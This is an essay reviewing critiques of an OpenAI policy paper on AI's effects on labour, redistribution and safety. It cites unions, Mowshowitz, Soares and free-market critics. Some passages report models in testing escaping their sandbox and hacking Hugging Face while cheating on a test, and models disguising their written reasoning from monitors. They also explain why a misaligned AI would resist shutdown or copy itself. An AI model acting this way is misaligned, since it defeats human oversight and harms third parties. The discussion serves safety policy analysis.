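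On the day Callinan's article appeared, leaders of several large American unions held a press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted Congress to pause data centre construction. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, said a handful of billionaires wanted all the profits. Nobody Axios quoted mentioned OpenAI's paper. But Axios saw possible common ground in the 32-hour week, which Fain had been pushing for and some people in AI had suggested could happen.

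Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing-home workers and runs WorkFour, a campaign for the four-day week, thinks the AFL-CIO asks for too little. His Labor Notes article, *Labor's Answer to A.I.?*, also does not mention OpenAI's paper. In it, he calls transparency, consultation and procedural safeguards "necessary but insufficient". He argues that they protect what workers already have and that nobody gets excited about them. He wants unions to demand a 32-hour week at full pay, so that workers get their share of the gains as time off.

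OpenAI also suggests a 32-hour week, on terms very close to those in the union contract at the fundraising website Kickstarter. Under that contract, the shorter week "is premised on" full pay for 80% of the time and "100 percent productivity". Reddy writes that Kickstarter's staff won the 32-hour week in 2021, when management was supportive and workers were hard to find. By 2025 those conditions had reversed, and the staff went on strike for 42 days to defend it.

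Reddy's account also contradicts the Substack essay's claim that American companies have never voluntarily shared productivity gains. He says employers introduced most of the four-day weeks so far, and he cites trials in which nearly all the employers kept the schedule. Companies do sometimes share gains when it suits them. Kickstarter is better evidence for the narrower claim that workers need some way to keep the gains when sharing them stops suiting the company. Nemitz similarly compares OpenAI's optional trials with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which rests on binding agreements between unions and employers.

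Unions already negotiate contract terms on AI. In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labour, lists limits on surveillance and protection against displacement among the safeguards they have won. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) attributes this partly to lax federal oversight, which pushes unions to negotiate protections for themselves.

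This route has limited reach because only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a company that accepts strict terms may lose business to a competitor with no union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* therefore recommends agreements that cover a whole industry. Federal preemption, the override of state law by federal law, stands in the way. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, Patrick Oakford asks Congress to lift it for bargaining with several employers over AI. He complains that policymakers who focus on AI do not give serious attention to labour reform.

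The labour movement also has a bill ready, the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and penalise employers who break labour law. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. The Economic Policy Institute recommends it as a response to AI, and In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urges unions to press the incoming Democratic Congress for it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, though doing so would have answered much of the criticism from labour.

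### What the New Deal gave unions

Nemitz calls OpenAI's comparison with the New Deal "both flattering and misleading", because the New Deal shifted power between capital and labour as well as creating benefits.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, also known as the Wagner Act, did more than any other law to shift the balance of power between employers and workers. It gave most private-sector employees, though not farm or domestic workers, the right to organise, bargain collectively and strike. If a majority in a workplace chose a union, the employer had to negotiate with it. The Act also banned employers from sacking people for union activity and created a federal board that ran union elections and could order companies to reinstate workers with back pay. It set no wages or hours, but it gave workers a procedure for winning things that Congress had not thought of. OpenAI's list of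 proposals includes many benefits but no similar procedure.

The critics' second point is that industrialists did not volunteer the New Deal reforms. Callinan writes that the New Deal came from the pressure of organised labour, not from a boardroom. Nemitz says the reforms "were not gifts from industrialists" and that they placed binding obligations on companies. The Substack author, who denies making a pro-labour argument, recounts decades of industrial violence, from the steelworkers who died at Homestead in 1892 to the ten strikers whom police killed at Republic Steel in 1937. In that history, the author says, a company like OpenAI would have been the target. Writing that "The New Deal was not a PDF", the author ridicules the idea of reaching the same result through workshops, an email address and API credits.

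The broad point is sound. Employers fought the Wagner Act in Congress and then in the courts, until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. But the essay oversimplifies the history when it describes the New Deal as something workers achieved through "domestic insurgency". Most of the battles it lists took place more than a decade earlier, and unions lost members through the 1920s. The mass unemployment of the Depression, Roosevelt's election victories and a wave of strikes in 1934 were more immediate causes. The killings at Republic Steel came two years after the Act, so they show how hard the new rights were to enforce, not how workers won them.

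When the Roosevelt administration prepared what became Social Security, it appointed both union leaders and executives from General Electric, Eastman Kodak and Standard Oil of New Jersey to its advisory council. This precedent supports letting a company like OpenAI help with the design, which the Substack author would not allow. It does not support letting the company decide who else takes part, as OpenAI does when it chooses the recipients of its grants.

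OpenAI could fairly reply that the violence is a reason to start early, since a country should expand its safety net without a generation of bloodshed if it can. But even an early, peaceful settlement has to bind companies when it becomes expensive for them. In the 1930s, strikes and votes gave employers a reason to accept such terms. Callinan objects that OpenAI hopes for such a settlement without proposing to strengthen anyone who could insist on it.

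### OpenAI's dealings with unions

OpenAI does work with unions. *Our approach to public policy*, on its website, lists "labor union partnerships" as one of the company's methods and says they are meant to ensure workers have a voice in the AI transition. In March 2026, a month before the paper came out, OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions. Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the deal aimed to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships on AI infrastructure projects. Altman said in the NABTU announcement that "ensuring the benefits of AI reach everyone starts with the workers who will build" that infrastructure. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also have a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers to train schoolteachers to use AI.

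These partnerships give union members valuable work and training, but they do not give a call-centre worker or a paralegal any say over the AI system an employer brings in. OpenAI summarised the discussion at an event with both unions' presidents as being about "moving from resistance to adoption". Microsoft went further in December 2023, when it made an agreement on AI with the AFL-CIO and, according to New America, pledged to stay neutral if its employees tried to organise. Such a pledge restricts the company that makes it, and OpenAI could have recommended it to every employer that uses AI.

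The partnerships also show that labour groups differ in their criticisms and demands. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, describes how data centres have split the labour movement. Building them brought in more than $133 billion of construction spending over two years, while other private commercial building shrank. The work gave one electricians' local in Northern Virginia longer hours and hundreds of new apprentices. Construction unions have fought proposals to halt data centres, while the president of an office workers' union argued that labour should unite against the centres because of the technology they make possible.

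Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, stood with Sanders in April and said a human being should be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". But over the summer she said her union did not support a national moratorium on data centres. Giving unions a formal role would therefore leave open how they would use it. Electricians who build data centres and office workers who fear the software may want opposite things from the same company, so a federation that represents both will find it hard to advocate for either group.

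### Redistribution or bargaining power

A more fundamental reply is that workers might do better with money than with power over their employer's software. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* criticises OpenAI's paper for offering "redistribution without restructuring", but some readers would consider that an advantage. Searchlight Institute praised the OpenAI paper's "solid foundation of redistributive ideas", and Mowshowitz also prefers direct redistribution.

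The case for tax-financed payments is strong where unions are weak. A union contract protects people who already have a job in a unionised workplace, but it does little for a graduate whom nobody hires, a freelance translator, or the staff of a small firm that closes because a competitor automated first. A tax-financed payment would reach all of them. If unions used their leverage to block useful AI systems, they would also slow the growth that funds these payments, and some of the harm would fall on customers and other workers.

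OpenAI's own forecast raises a further problem for the unions. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI systems could do most of the work, as OpenAI expects of superintelligence, a strike would do an employer little harm, and a right to bargain would be worth much less. Reddy partly accepts this, urging unions to act now because displacement is still limited, "which means our leverage remains intact".

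But the same forecast makes redistribution less secure. If workers lose their economic leverage, they will have only their votes to defend the fund and the safety net against the companies that pay for them. OpenAI wants displaced workers to move into childcare and eldercare, which government programmes largely fund, while government payments top up their incomes. The Substack author argues that this could lead to an economy in which one class would own the AI systems and another would "circulate government transfers through care services". Looking after children and old people is productive work whoever pays for it, so the author is wrong to say that such an economy would create no wealth. The worry about ownership is more serious, and a public wealth fund would answer it only if the fund held a large enough stake and citizens had some control over it.

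Most labour groups treat a stronger safety net and collective bargaining as compatible. The first AI policy brief from the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO's technology institute covered unemployment insurance and the safety net, and the second covered collective bargaining. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*, the AFL-CIO and other unions ask for national worker protections that would also cover non-union workers and that states could exceed. Neither this letter nor the AFL-CIO's principles discusses OpenAI's paper. A union could support nearly all of OpenAI's economic proposals and still want the right to negotiate over the AI system in its members' workplace, because a wealth fund would not help a worker whom the system scored unfairly.

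## Zvi Mowshowitz and the charge that the paper avoids superintelligence

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could make the AI systems OpenAI expects to build follow agreed terms. A union that bargains over an AI system assumes that the employer can do this. Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's "new deal" with the words "No deal" in his review, *OpenAI #16: A History and a Proposal*, which came out within days of the paper. The review also covered *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman, which he thought mostly fair.

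Mowshowitz mainly objects that nothing in the paper is "downstream" of the prospect of minds "smarter, faster, more competitive and more capable than us". He writes that a company introducing the car or the internet might publish the same sort of document. Two of OpenAI's three goals, sharing prosperity and widening access, concern distribution. The third is to mitigate risks, and OpenAI warns that without mitigation "people will be harmed". Mowshowitz thinks nobody who took those risks seriously would put it so mildly.

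Mowshowitz is right that most of the paper's twenty ideas don't depend on superintelligence, but "nothing" goes too far. If AI progress stopped at systems about as able as a good office worker, many people would still lose their jobs, and a wealth fund, retraining and portable benefits would make just as much sense. So would limits on government use of AI and defences against cyberattacks. But OpenAI also wants plans for systems that act on their own and copy themselves, which cars never required. Mowshowitz partly concedes this, writing of that proposal, "now we're starting to have a conversation."

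### What losing control would mean

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Programmers can usually trace and repair a fault in ordinary software because they wrote the instructions, but nobody writes out the aims of a large AI model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of computing power, and the result is too complex for them to describe fully. They reward the system for behaving well in training, then rely on it to behave well in situations that training did not include. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of when this works.

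A system with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. It will usually fail to reach that goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. A car with bad brakes can kill people, but it doesn't resist being repaired. A weak system can do little to prevent a shutdown, but one more capable than its operators might hide what it is doing, persuade someone to help it, or copy itself to other computers.

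A small-scale example came in July 2026, three months after the paper. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reported that the models were trying to cheat on a test, and that OpenAI had removed their guardrails for the exercise. Pachocki writes that the agents still followed the rule against manipulating people, but did other things that went against the spirit of their training, having failed to generalise from its other rules.

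OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The company could still stop its systems, so this was far from the disaster Mowshowitz fears, but no human attacker had told the models to break in.

### Redistribution without mandates

Mowshowitz calls the economic proposals a "grab bag" and says that what matters is the intent to redistribute as needed, which he would do through taxes and payments. He asks how government could require worker voice "without paralyzing the economy and killing companies", and calls it a very inefficient way to protect workers. He rejects efficiency dividends for the same reason, adding that governments have no business converting productivity gains into shorter hours and that such attempts tend to go badly.

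This argument relies on the idea of deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax or rule prevents a deal that would have left everyone better off. Suppose an AI system would save a firm $1 million a year and cost its staff $300,000 in lost pay. If the staff can block the system, they keep their $300,000 and the firm forgoes the $1 million in savings. If the government instead taxes the gain and pays the staff $300,000, the staff are no poorer and $700,000 is left over. Mowshowitz claims "minimal" rather than zero deadweight loss because taxes also discourage some useful activity.

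The arithmetic works for lost pay but not for everything workers want a voice in, since a payment doesn't correct an unfair score or end all-day camera surveillance. Mowshowitz also attacks a stronger policy than the one OpenAI proposed. OpenAI suggested incentives for trials of a shorter week and named no legal form for worker voice. He rejects these ideas on the assumption that employers would have to comply, whereas labour critics object that employers could refuse.

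His objection to the tax proposals is more precise. American employers owe payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a bookkeeper on $60,000 costs $64,590. An AI system that did the same work for $62,000 would be cheaper, but only because of the tax. A higher tax on profits would not change this, because it would take the same share of the firm's profit whichever option the firm chose. Mowshowitz concludes that government has to tackle this tax difference "head-on". He suggests cutting income taxes and asks why OpenAI didn't consider taxes on consumption.

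Mowshowitz overlooks that OpenAI also listed possible taxes on automated labour, which would narrow the gap directly. He and Altman are closer on this point than the review suggests. At OpenAI's launch-day event, Altman said that if AI does most intellectual work, governments will probably have to explore taxing that work instead of human income.

Mowshowitz thinks a government with massive debts should not set up a public wealth fund at all. His second argument follows more directly from superintelligence. He argues that the fund adds nothing, because a government that can tax AI companies doesn't need to own shares in them to distribute their profits, and one too weak to tax them would also be too weak to make use of its shares. This leaves out the fund's practical appeal, since voters may defend a dividend paid to them personally more fiercely than a tax. But he is right that the fund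 would not protect anyone from a company, or an AI system, that had become more powerful than the state.

Mowshowitz likes adaptive safety nets best of all the economic ideas, writing "Yes, this is The Way". He doubts only that the extra support would be temporary, and asks, "Won't the situation only escalate?" OpenAI's package would phase out when conditions settled. A speaker at the launch event called such measures "counter-cyclical", meaning that spending rises in a recession and falls in the recovery. But OpenAI doesn't forecast a cycle. Its speakers gave March 2028 as the official goal for an automated AI researcher, and expected progress to speed up after that. If they are right, job losses could pass the threshold and stay above it. The automatic payments would then continue, and legislators who had budgeted for a temporary programme would need permanent funding.

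Mowshowitz reads three proposals as requests for money. He responds to help for AI-based startups with "Give us money" and to the right to AI with "Give us all the money". He makes the same criticism of grid expansion, but agrees that the country needs it and would focus on removing regulatory barriers. He sees limited room for displaced workers in care and teaching, except where training and licensing limit the number of workers, as with doctors and nurses. He supports making it easier for workers to keep benefits when they change jobs, though for reasons unrelated to AI.

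### Which safety measures bear on the risk

OpenAI could reply that a paper mostly about economic policy need not solve alignment, because the company deals with it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among the risks it covers and describes how the company responds to critical incidents. Mowshowitz also quotes a member of OpenAI's alignment team, who calls it one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. Mowshowitz accepts that this work is worth doing, but calls it "mundane alignment" because it improves present systems. He does not think it amounts to a workable plan for superintelligent ones.

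The reply is not enough because OpenAI went beyond jobs and taxes and named loss of control as a risk of the transition. In the passage that Crews quotes, it adds that avoiding such outcomes requires institutions and safeguards that keep advanced systems "safe, controllable, and aligned". It then offered nine ideas for a resilient society, and readers can fairly ask which of them would help prevent loss of control.

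| Proposal | Mowshowitz's verdict | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems for emerging risks | "muddle through like always" | Some, because a runaway system would find well-defended computers harder to enter |
| AI trust stack | Helpful on the margin | Little, though it could help people trace what a system did |
| Audits | Necessary but insufficient | Direct, if auditors see models early and someone can act on the results |
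| Model-containment playbooks | A start, but OpenAI doesn't seem to grasp the difficulty | Direct, but only once other safeguards have failed |
| Mission-aligned governance | Good idea, but "How's it working out for you?" | Indirect, since a board could choose caution over revenue |
| Guardrails for government use | Necessary, but "Or else what?" | None, because they restrict officials whose systems obey them |
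| Public input | Those in power ignore it, and the public lacks the knowledge | None, because it settles how systems should behave, not whether they will |
| Incident reporting | "Okay, sure" | Direct, because one developer's near miss can warn the others |
| International network | "Good idea" | Some through shared information, and much more if it could slow development |

OpenAI's paper proposes auditing the most capable models before and after release. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, so a check just before release would have come too late. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch argues that governments and companies have concentrated on outsiders who misuse AI products and should do much more about the models that developers use internally. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, similarly told Common Dreams that "we cannot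 rely solely on testing models just before commercial release". Audits that began during training could meet this objection, but OpenAI did not ask for that in April.

Auditors would also need to know what to look for. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It avoids training the model on that reasoning, so that the model is less likely to learn to disguise it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. An auditor could therefore pass a dangerous model in good faith. Even a reliable audit reduces the risk only if a bad result has consequences, and Pachocki now wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". These would go further than the auditing standards in OpenAI's paper, because a developer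 that failed to meet them would have to stop development.

Mowshowitz writes only two words about incident reporting, which deserves more. Hugging Face announced the July attack days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Linch suspects there may have been other major incidents the public doesn't know about. A duty to report near misses would reveal problems while they are still small.

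However, the comparison with aviation has a limit. Airlines can learn from a crash because the rest of the industry survives it. A reporting system would work for AI only if smaller failures came before serious ones, with enough time between them to react. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, an earlier critique of OpenAI's step-by-step approach, Mowshowitz predicted that "We will inevitably respond too late." The July attack supports OpenAI to the extent that a warning did come first, but developers and governments may still fail to respond in time.

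### How anyone would contain a released system

Mowshowitz found the proposal for containment playbooks the most interesting of the safety measures. He asked why OpenAI believed that anyone could contain such a system, and how they would do it. He saw no sign that OpenAI understood how hard containment would be.

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut it down and change any passwords it may have taken. Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that make the model work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers cannot recall such a model after release. Users can also get round its safeguards with carefully worded requests or by training it a little further.

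A released model can also become more capable later. In the discussion of *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one writer gives the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply turn it into a model that reasons at length, using only about 1,000 worked examples. A test on release day would have missed this ability, because the techniques that brought it out came later, when copies of the model were already widespread.

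OpenAI's paper also addresses systems that spread by themselves. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written about "self-sovereign" agents, which Axios describes as able to earn money and buy their own computing power. OpenAI wants to learn from cybersecurity and public health, but they offer only partial guidance here. When malicious software spreads, responders disconnect the infected machines and repair the flaw that let it in. Health authorities isolate the sick and trace their contacts. Unlike a virus, a system more capable than the responders might read the response plan and work around it.

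A playbook could still help against a weaker system, or one that depends on something people control. Large models need expensive chips, mostly in data centres whose owners could find out who is renting them. An agent that pays for computing needs an account, which a bank or exchange could freeze. Companies and governments would have to agree in advance who may order such steps and how quickly. This work is useful, though it would not justify releasing a system that might need containing. OpenAI could have made its proposal much more convincing by describing some of the work.

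Altman gave OpenAI's best defence of this approach at the launch event. He said early safety thinking assumed there would be very few AI systems, so aligning them would be enough. He now expects many, including open-source models from other developers, which would mean that even a careful company could not protect the world by controlling its own products. He argued that society needs its own defences, though "this doesn't get us off the hook" for building safe systems. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* criticises the economic proposals but describes the attention to safety after release as a real change.

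The argument is sound for Altman's examples of hackers using AI to find flaws in software and someone using it to design a pathogen. In both cases a person is misusing a system that obeys. Defenders facing a system that no longer obeys and is more capable than they are would need AI of similar ability that they could trust. Pachocki likewise writes that defence will need "powerful, aligned AI". This kind of resilience therefore depends on somebody first solving the alignment problem, at least for the defenders' own systems.

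### What a serious answer would contain

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, read the paper more generously. His nonprofit campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Soares was glad that OpenAI had been clear about loss of control, a phrase he took as partly a euphemism for "we might make a superintelligence that kills everyone." But he said OpenAI would need a better response than trying its best to contain such a system. He wrote that a fellowship to study wealth funds, four-day weeks and containment playbooks does not fulfill the company's duties to "the civilization you're gambling with".

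Soares asked OpenAI to say openly that the technology is "horribly dangerous and we would prefer the global pace be much slower". OpenAI could say this and keep competing until others slowed down too, and saying it would make it easier for governments to act. He added that it was no longer 2023 and OpenAI did not have to soft-pedal.

Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI downplayed the issue far less in 2023, and he was right. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, referred to "the possibility of existential risk" and concluded that "we can't just be reactive". It suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict deployment.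 Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find projects to inspect.

The 2023 article did not call for a halt to development. It said that preventing superintelligence altogether might take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. It also acknowledged that how to make a superintelligence safe was an open research question. But its proposals addressed the prospect of systems far more capable than people by trying to control whether and how quickly anyone builds them. Most of the April 2026 ideas deal with what happens once such systems exist. The international network that OpenAI proposed in April would share information about capabilities and risks, whereas the 2023 authority could have refused permission to deploy.

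A serious answer would probably combine the two. It would set a standard of proof that a developer must meet before training or using a more capable system, including inside its own laboratory. Someone other than the developer would check the proof and could halt the work, and rival countries would need a way to verify each other's compliance. It would also say what happens if nobody finds a way to align such systems. OpenAI's audits and incident reports could provide some of the evidence for those decisions, but the paper gives nobody the job of making them.

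Other safety advocates said less about what the paper omitted. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Goldman that some of the suggestions, such as auditing, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses of AI, were good ideas. His main doubts, like those of Daniel Eth, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, were about OpenAI's political spending. Mowshowitz also says he will believe the company when it uses its money and political influence to support these proposals. But OpenAI could pass that test of sincerity and still have no plan for loss of control.

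Later in 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote much of what Soares had asked for. In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

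On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman's reason does follow from the prospect of superior minds. They wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

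The July attack may explain some of the change in tone, but the 2023 article and the June proposal both came before it. So OpenAI already had stronger ideas in April but left them out of a paper that named loss of control as a danger. It may have judged that Washington would rather discuss wages and taxes than a slowdown.

OpenAI's November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, still falls short of Soares's request in one respect, because Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI as if someone else were in charge of it. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.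 The delay was short but did not depend on other companies agreeing to wait.

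## Free-market objections to central planning and redistribution

Soares and Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to ask for stronger action on superintelligence, but free-market critics think OpenAI already asks government to do too much. They worry less about AI companies than about what officials would do with the money and authority OpenAI wants to give them.

### What Nicastro would keep and reject

In Reason on 8 April, Nicastro approved of three of the twenty ideas. He likes portable benefits, because people who get health insurance and pensions through an employer find it harder to change jobs, and ready-made support for new businesses, because it would spare founders some paperwork. He also prefers OpenAI's call for more energy infrastructure to a national moratorium on data centres.

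He rejects the higher taxes on capital, the public wealth fund and the larger safety net. He cites research from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, linking higher corporate tax rates to less research spending and fewer patents. He adds that taxing capital gains discourages investment in startups. These are real drawbacks, but OpenAI did not specify tax rates, so nobody can say how large they would be.

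He argues against the fund because government manages money badly, citing the $1.48 trillion in debt that state and local pension plans have run up and the coming insolvency of Social Security's trust fund. But pension plans get into debt when legislators promise fixed benefits and contribute too little to pay for them. A fund that pays out only part of what it earns has no fixed benefits to pay. The pension record better supports a different worry, that politicians would raise the dividend before an election and let the fund shrink. Alaska's politicians have fought over the size of their fund's dividend for years.

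Nicastro concedes that superintelligence will probably require changes to the safety net, but he objects to enlarging existing programmes. He quotes Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, who calls them "tried and failed", though neither says what should replace them.

The energy proposal is also less deregulatory than Nicastro's praise implies, because it includes subsidies and government equity stakes. Abduramanov (2026), in *AI Manifesto*, a critique for Ukraine's International Liberty Institute, calls those stakes "a form of partial nationalization". He points out that federal environmental reviews average four years, and would rather remove such barriers for everyone than let a federal body bypass them selectively.

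### Crews and "misalignment by design"

The subtitle of Crews's June paper describes plans like OpenAI's as "Progressive Tools to Control Society". He uses "progressive" to mean a tradition more than a party, since he makes similar complaints about AI plans from the Trump White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. He mainly objects that subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships entangle companies with the state. He calls the result "misalignment by design", because AI would develop under political direction instead of market discipline.

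Crews also dislikes how OpenAI sees the public, finding a "caretaker attitude" in the right to AI. He says that moving displaced workers into care jobs would create a "pedicure-and-backrub economy". He argues that people should need less welfare if AI makes the country richer, yet OpenAI uses AI to justify more. He even distrusts portable benefits, which he expects to add "a broader administrative overlay". OpenAI's wording could mean either private accounts or a large public programme, which may be why he and Nicastro disagree about it.

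Crews's warnings about surveillance come closest to supporting the subtitle. OpenAI wants some systems to "support investigation or intervention under clearly defined legal or safety conditions". Crews replies that Congress is still arguing over those conditions in its debate on foreign intelligence surveillance. Abduramanov similarly worries that containment playbooks would let a government declare an AI model dangerous and ban it before anyone has proved harm, and that the government may later widen the definition of "dangerous". He recalls that in the 1990s the United States limited encryption exports in the name of national security, which held back secure communications. Crews commends OpenAI for proposing limits on how governments use AI, but the company does not say who could order a system's containment or how a developer could appeal.

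Crews is less convincing when he argues that government is a greater threat than private firms. A month after his paper appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any government official directing them. He also cites, among other evidence that regulation made industries brittle, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused petrol shortages on the East Coast. But federal cybersecurity standards for pipelines were voluntary until that attack, so it is a poor example of harm from regulation.

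### What officials can know

Nicastro calls OpenAI "naive" about government's ability to allocate billions of dollars well. The best-known argument for this view comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want, what things cost to make and which ideas might work is scattered among millions of people and mostly unwritten. Prices convey some of it. When computer chips become scarce, their price rises and buyers give up their least valuable uses, though nobody has a list of all the uses. An official who allocates chips or investment lacks that information. Officials also correct mistakes more slowly, because a private investor who keeps backing bad companies runs out of money, while a government department can ask for a larger budget.

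Adam Thierer applies this argument to AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He does not mention OpenAI's paper. He argues against government ownership, which both Senator Sanders and the Trump administration were considering, but he also rejects such schemes when they come from "AI companies themselves". He describes markets as "a discovery process" and notes that some leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago.

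Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) make the same point for the Cato Institute in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*. They cite a 1998 headline announcing that Yahoo had won the search wars and a 2007 headline asking whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. If the government had invested in either company, it would have had a reason to protect that company from Google or Facebook.

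This argument applies to some of OpenAI's ideas much more than others. As Abduramanov notes, officials would have to decide which AI systems satisfy the right to AI and what counts as a basic level of capability. They would also have to choose which energy projects to subsidise. Training people for care work assumes that planners know which jobs will last, and Crews expects AI to automate many care jobs too.

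A fund that bought a small stake in every listed company would not have to choose which companies to back, and cash benefits let people decide what to buy. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom*, which Thierer cites, that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing. OpenAI also proposes no price controls or production targets, so "central planning" is a poor description of most of the paper.

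The case against redistribution depends more on incentives. Abduramanov argues that generous automatic benefits give people less reason to retrain, and that a tax on automation is a tax on productivity. He adds that nobody can define what to tax, because a narrow definition of a robot leaves out language models and a broad one includes Microsoft Excel. The definition problem is serious, but Mowshowitz's payroll-tax example weighs against the productivity argument, since the present system already taxes the bookkeeper and not the software that replaces her.

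Crews and Abduramanov doubt that OpenAI's temporary safety net would ever shrink. Abduramanov cites the historian Robert Higgs, who found that crisis programmes tend to become permanent as they gain political defenders. But Abduramanov goes too far in claiming that automatic expansion followed by automatic rollback has no precedent. Since the 1970s, extended unemployment benefits in the United States have switched on and off with each state's unemployment rate. A rule that sets in advance when support ends is one of the better protections against the pattern Higgs described, although legislators can rewrite it.

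### Compliance costs and small firms

Crews expects reporting duties and other compliance rules to burden small companies most. Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, because a company needs someone to read the law and keep the records however many customers it has. Abduramanov cites a survey that put the cost of complying with the European Union's data protection law at $109,000 to $375,000 a year for small and medium-sized technology companies. At $300,000, a startup with $2 million in sales would spend 15% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $2 billion in sales could spend twenty times as much and use only 0.3% of its revenue. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that is proportionately more expensive for its competitors, even if it also has to pay to comply.

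OpenAI's plan to audit only the most capable models would protect today's small firms, but building a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time. If the law fixes the capability threshold, a startup may be able to build a model above it within a few years, and would then have to pay for the audit. Legislators could instead exempt small companies, but a dangerous model built by one of them might then escape the audit. Legislators could also keep raising the threshold, which is safe only if defences improve as quickly as the models.

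OpenAI suggests that government purchases could help create a market for auditors. Abduramanov also objects that these auditors would lobby for complicated rules, because their income would depend on such rules. Financial auditors have a similar interest, which is a good reason not to let auditors write the standards, but few people consider it a good reason to stop auditing companies.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

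A public wealth fund that held shares in AI companies would make the government part-owner of firms that it also regulates and buys from. Huddleston and DeHaven describe the resulting conflict of interest. A regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, and a procurement office may favour a company that the government partly owns. If an auditor found a serious fault in a new model shortly before its release, a delay would protect the public but cut the share price and the dividend that citizens expect.

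Huddleston and DeHaven were writing about direct government stakes of the kind Trump and Sanders wanted, which would also give the government influence over the companies' decisions. Thierer cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that officials would use a stake in an AI company to influence what its models tell people.

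Abduramanov argues against OpenAI's proposed fund itself, citing Norway's as a warning. Norway's fund has excluded more than 180 companies on ethical grounds, and political campaigns now fight over its choices. The American fund would be worse placed in one respect, because it would hold shares in companies that American officials audit. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government is not the main regulator of the companies in its portfolio.

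Independent managers and non-voting shares would remove most of the government's influence over the companies, but the government would still gain when their shares rose. It already has a financial interest in company profits through the 21% federal corporate tax, and few people think this makes it impossible for the government to regulate business. The tax gives officials little reason to favour one company because it applies to all of them, and a widely diversified fund would be similar. The risk of favouritism would grow with the proportion of the fund invested in a few AI developers, which OpenAI does not specify.

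In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer warns that if AI turns out to be a bubble, companies with government shareholders might ask taxpayers to rescue them. Instead of government ownership, he recommends "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations". His argument therefore seems to leave room for a higher corporate tax rate, one of the proposals that Nicastro rejects.

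### Two theories of regulatory capture

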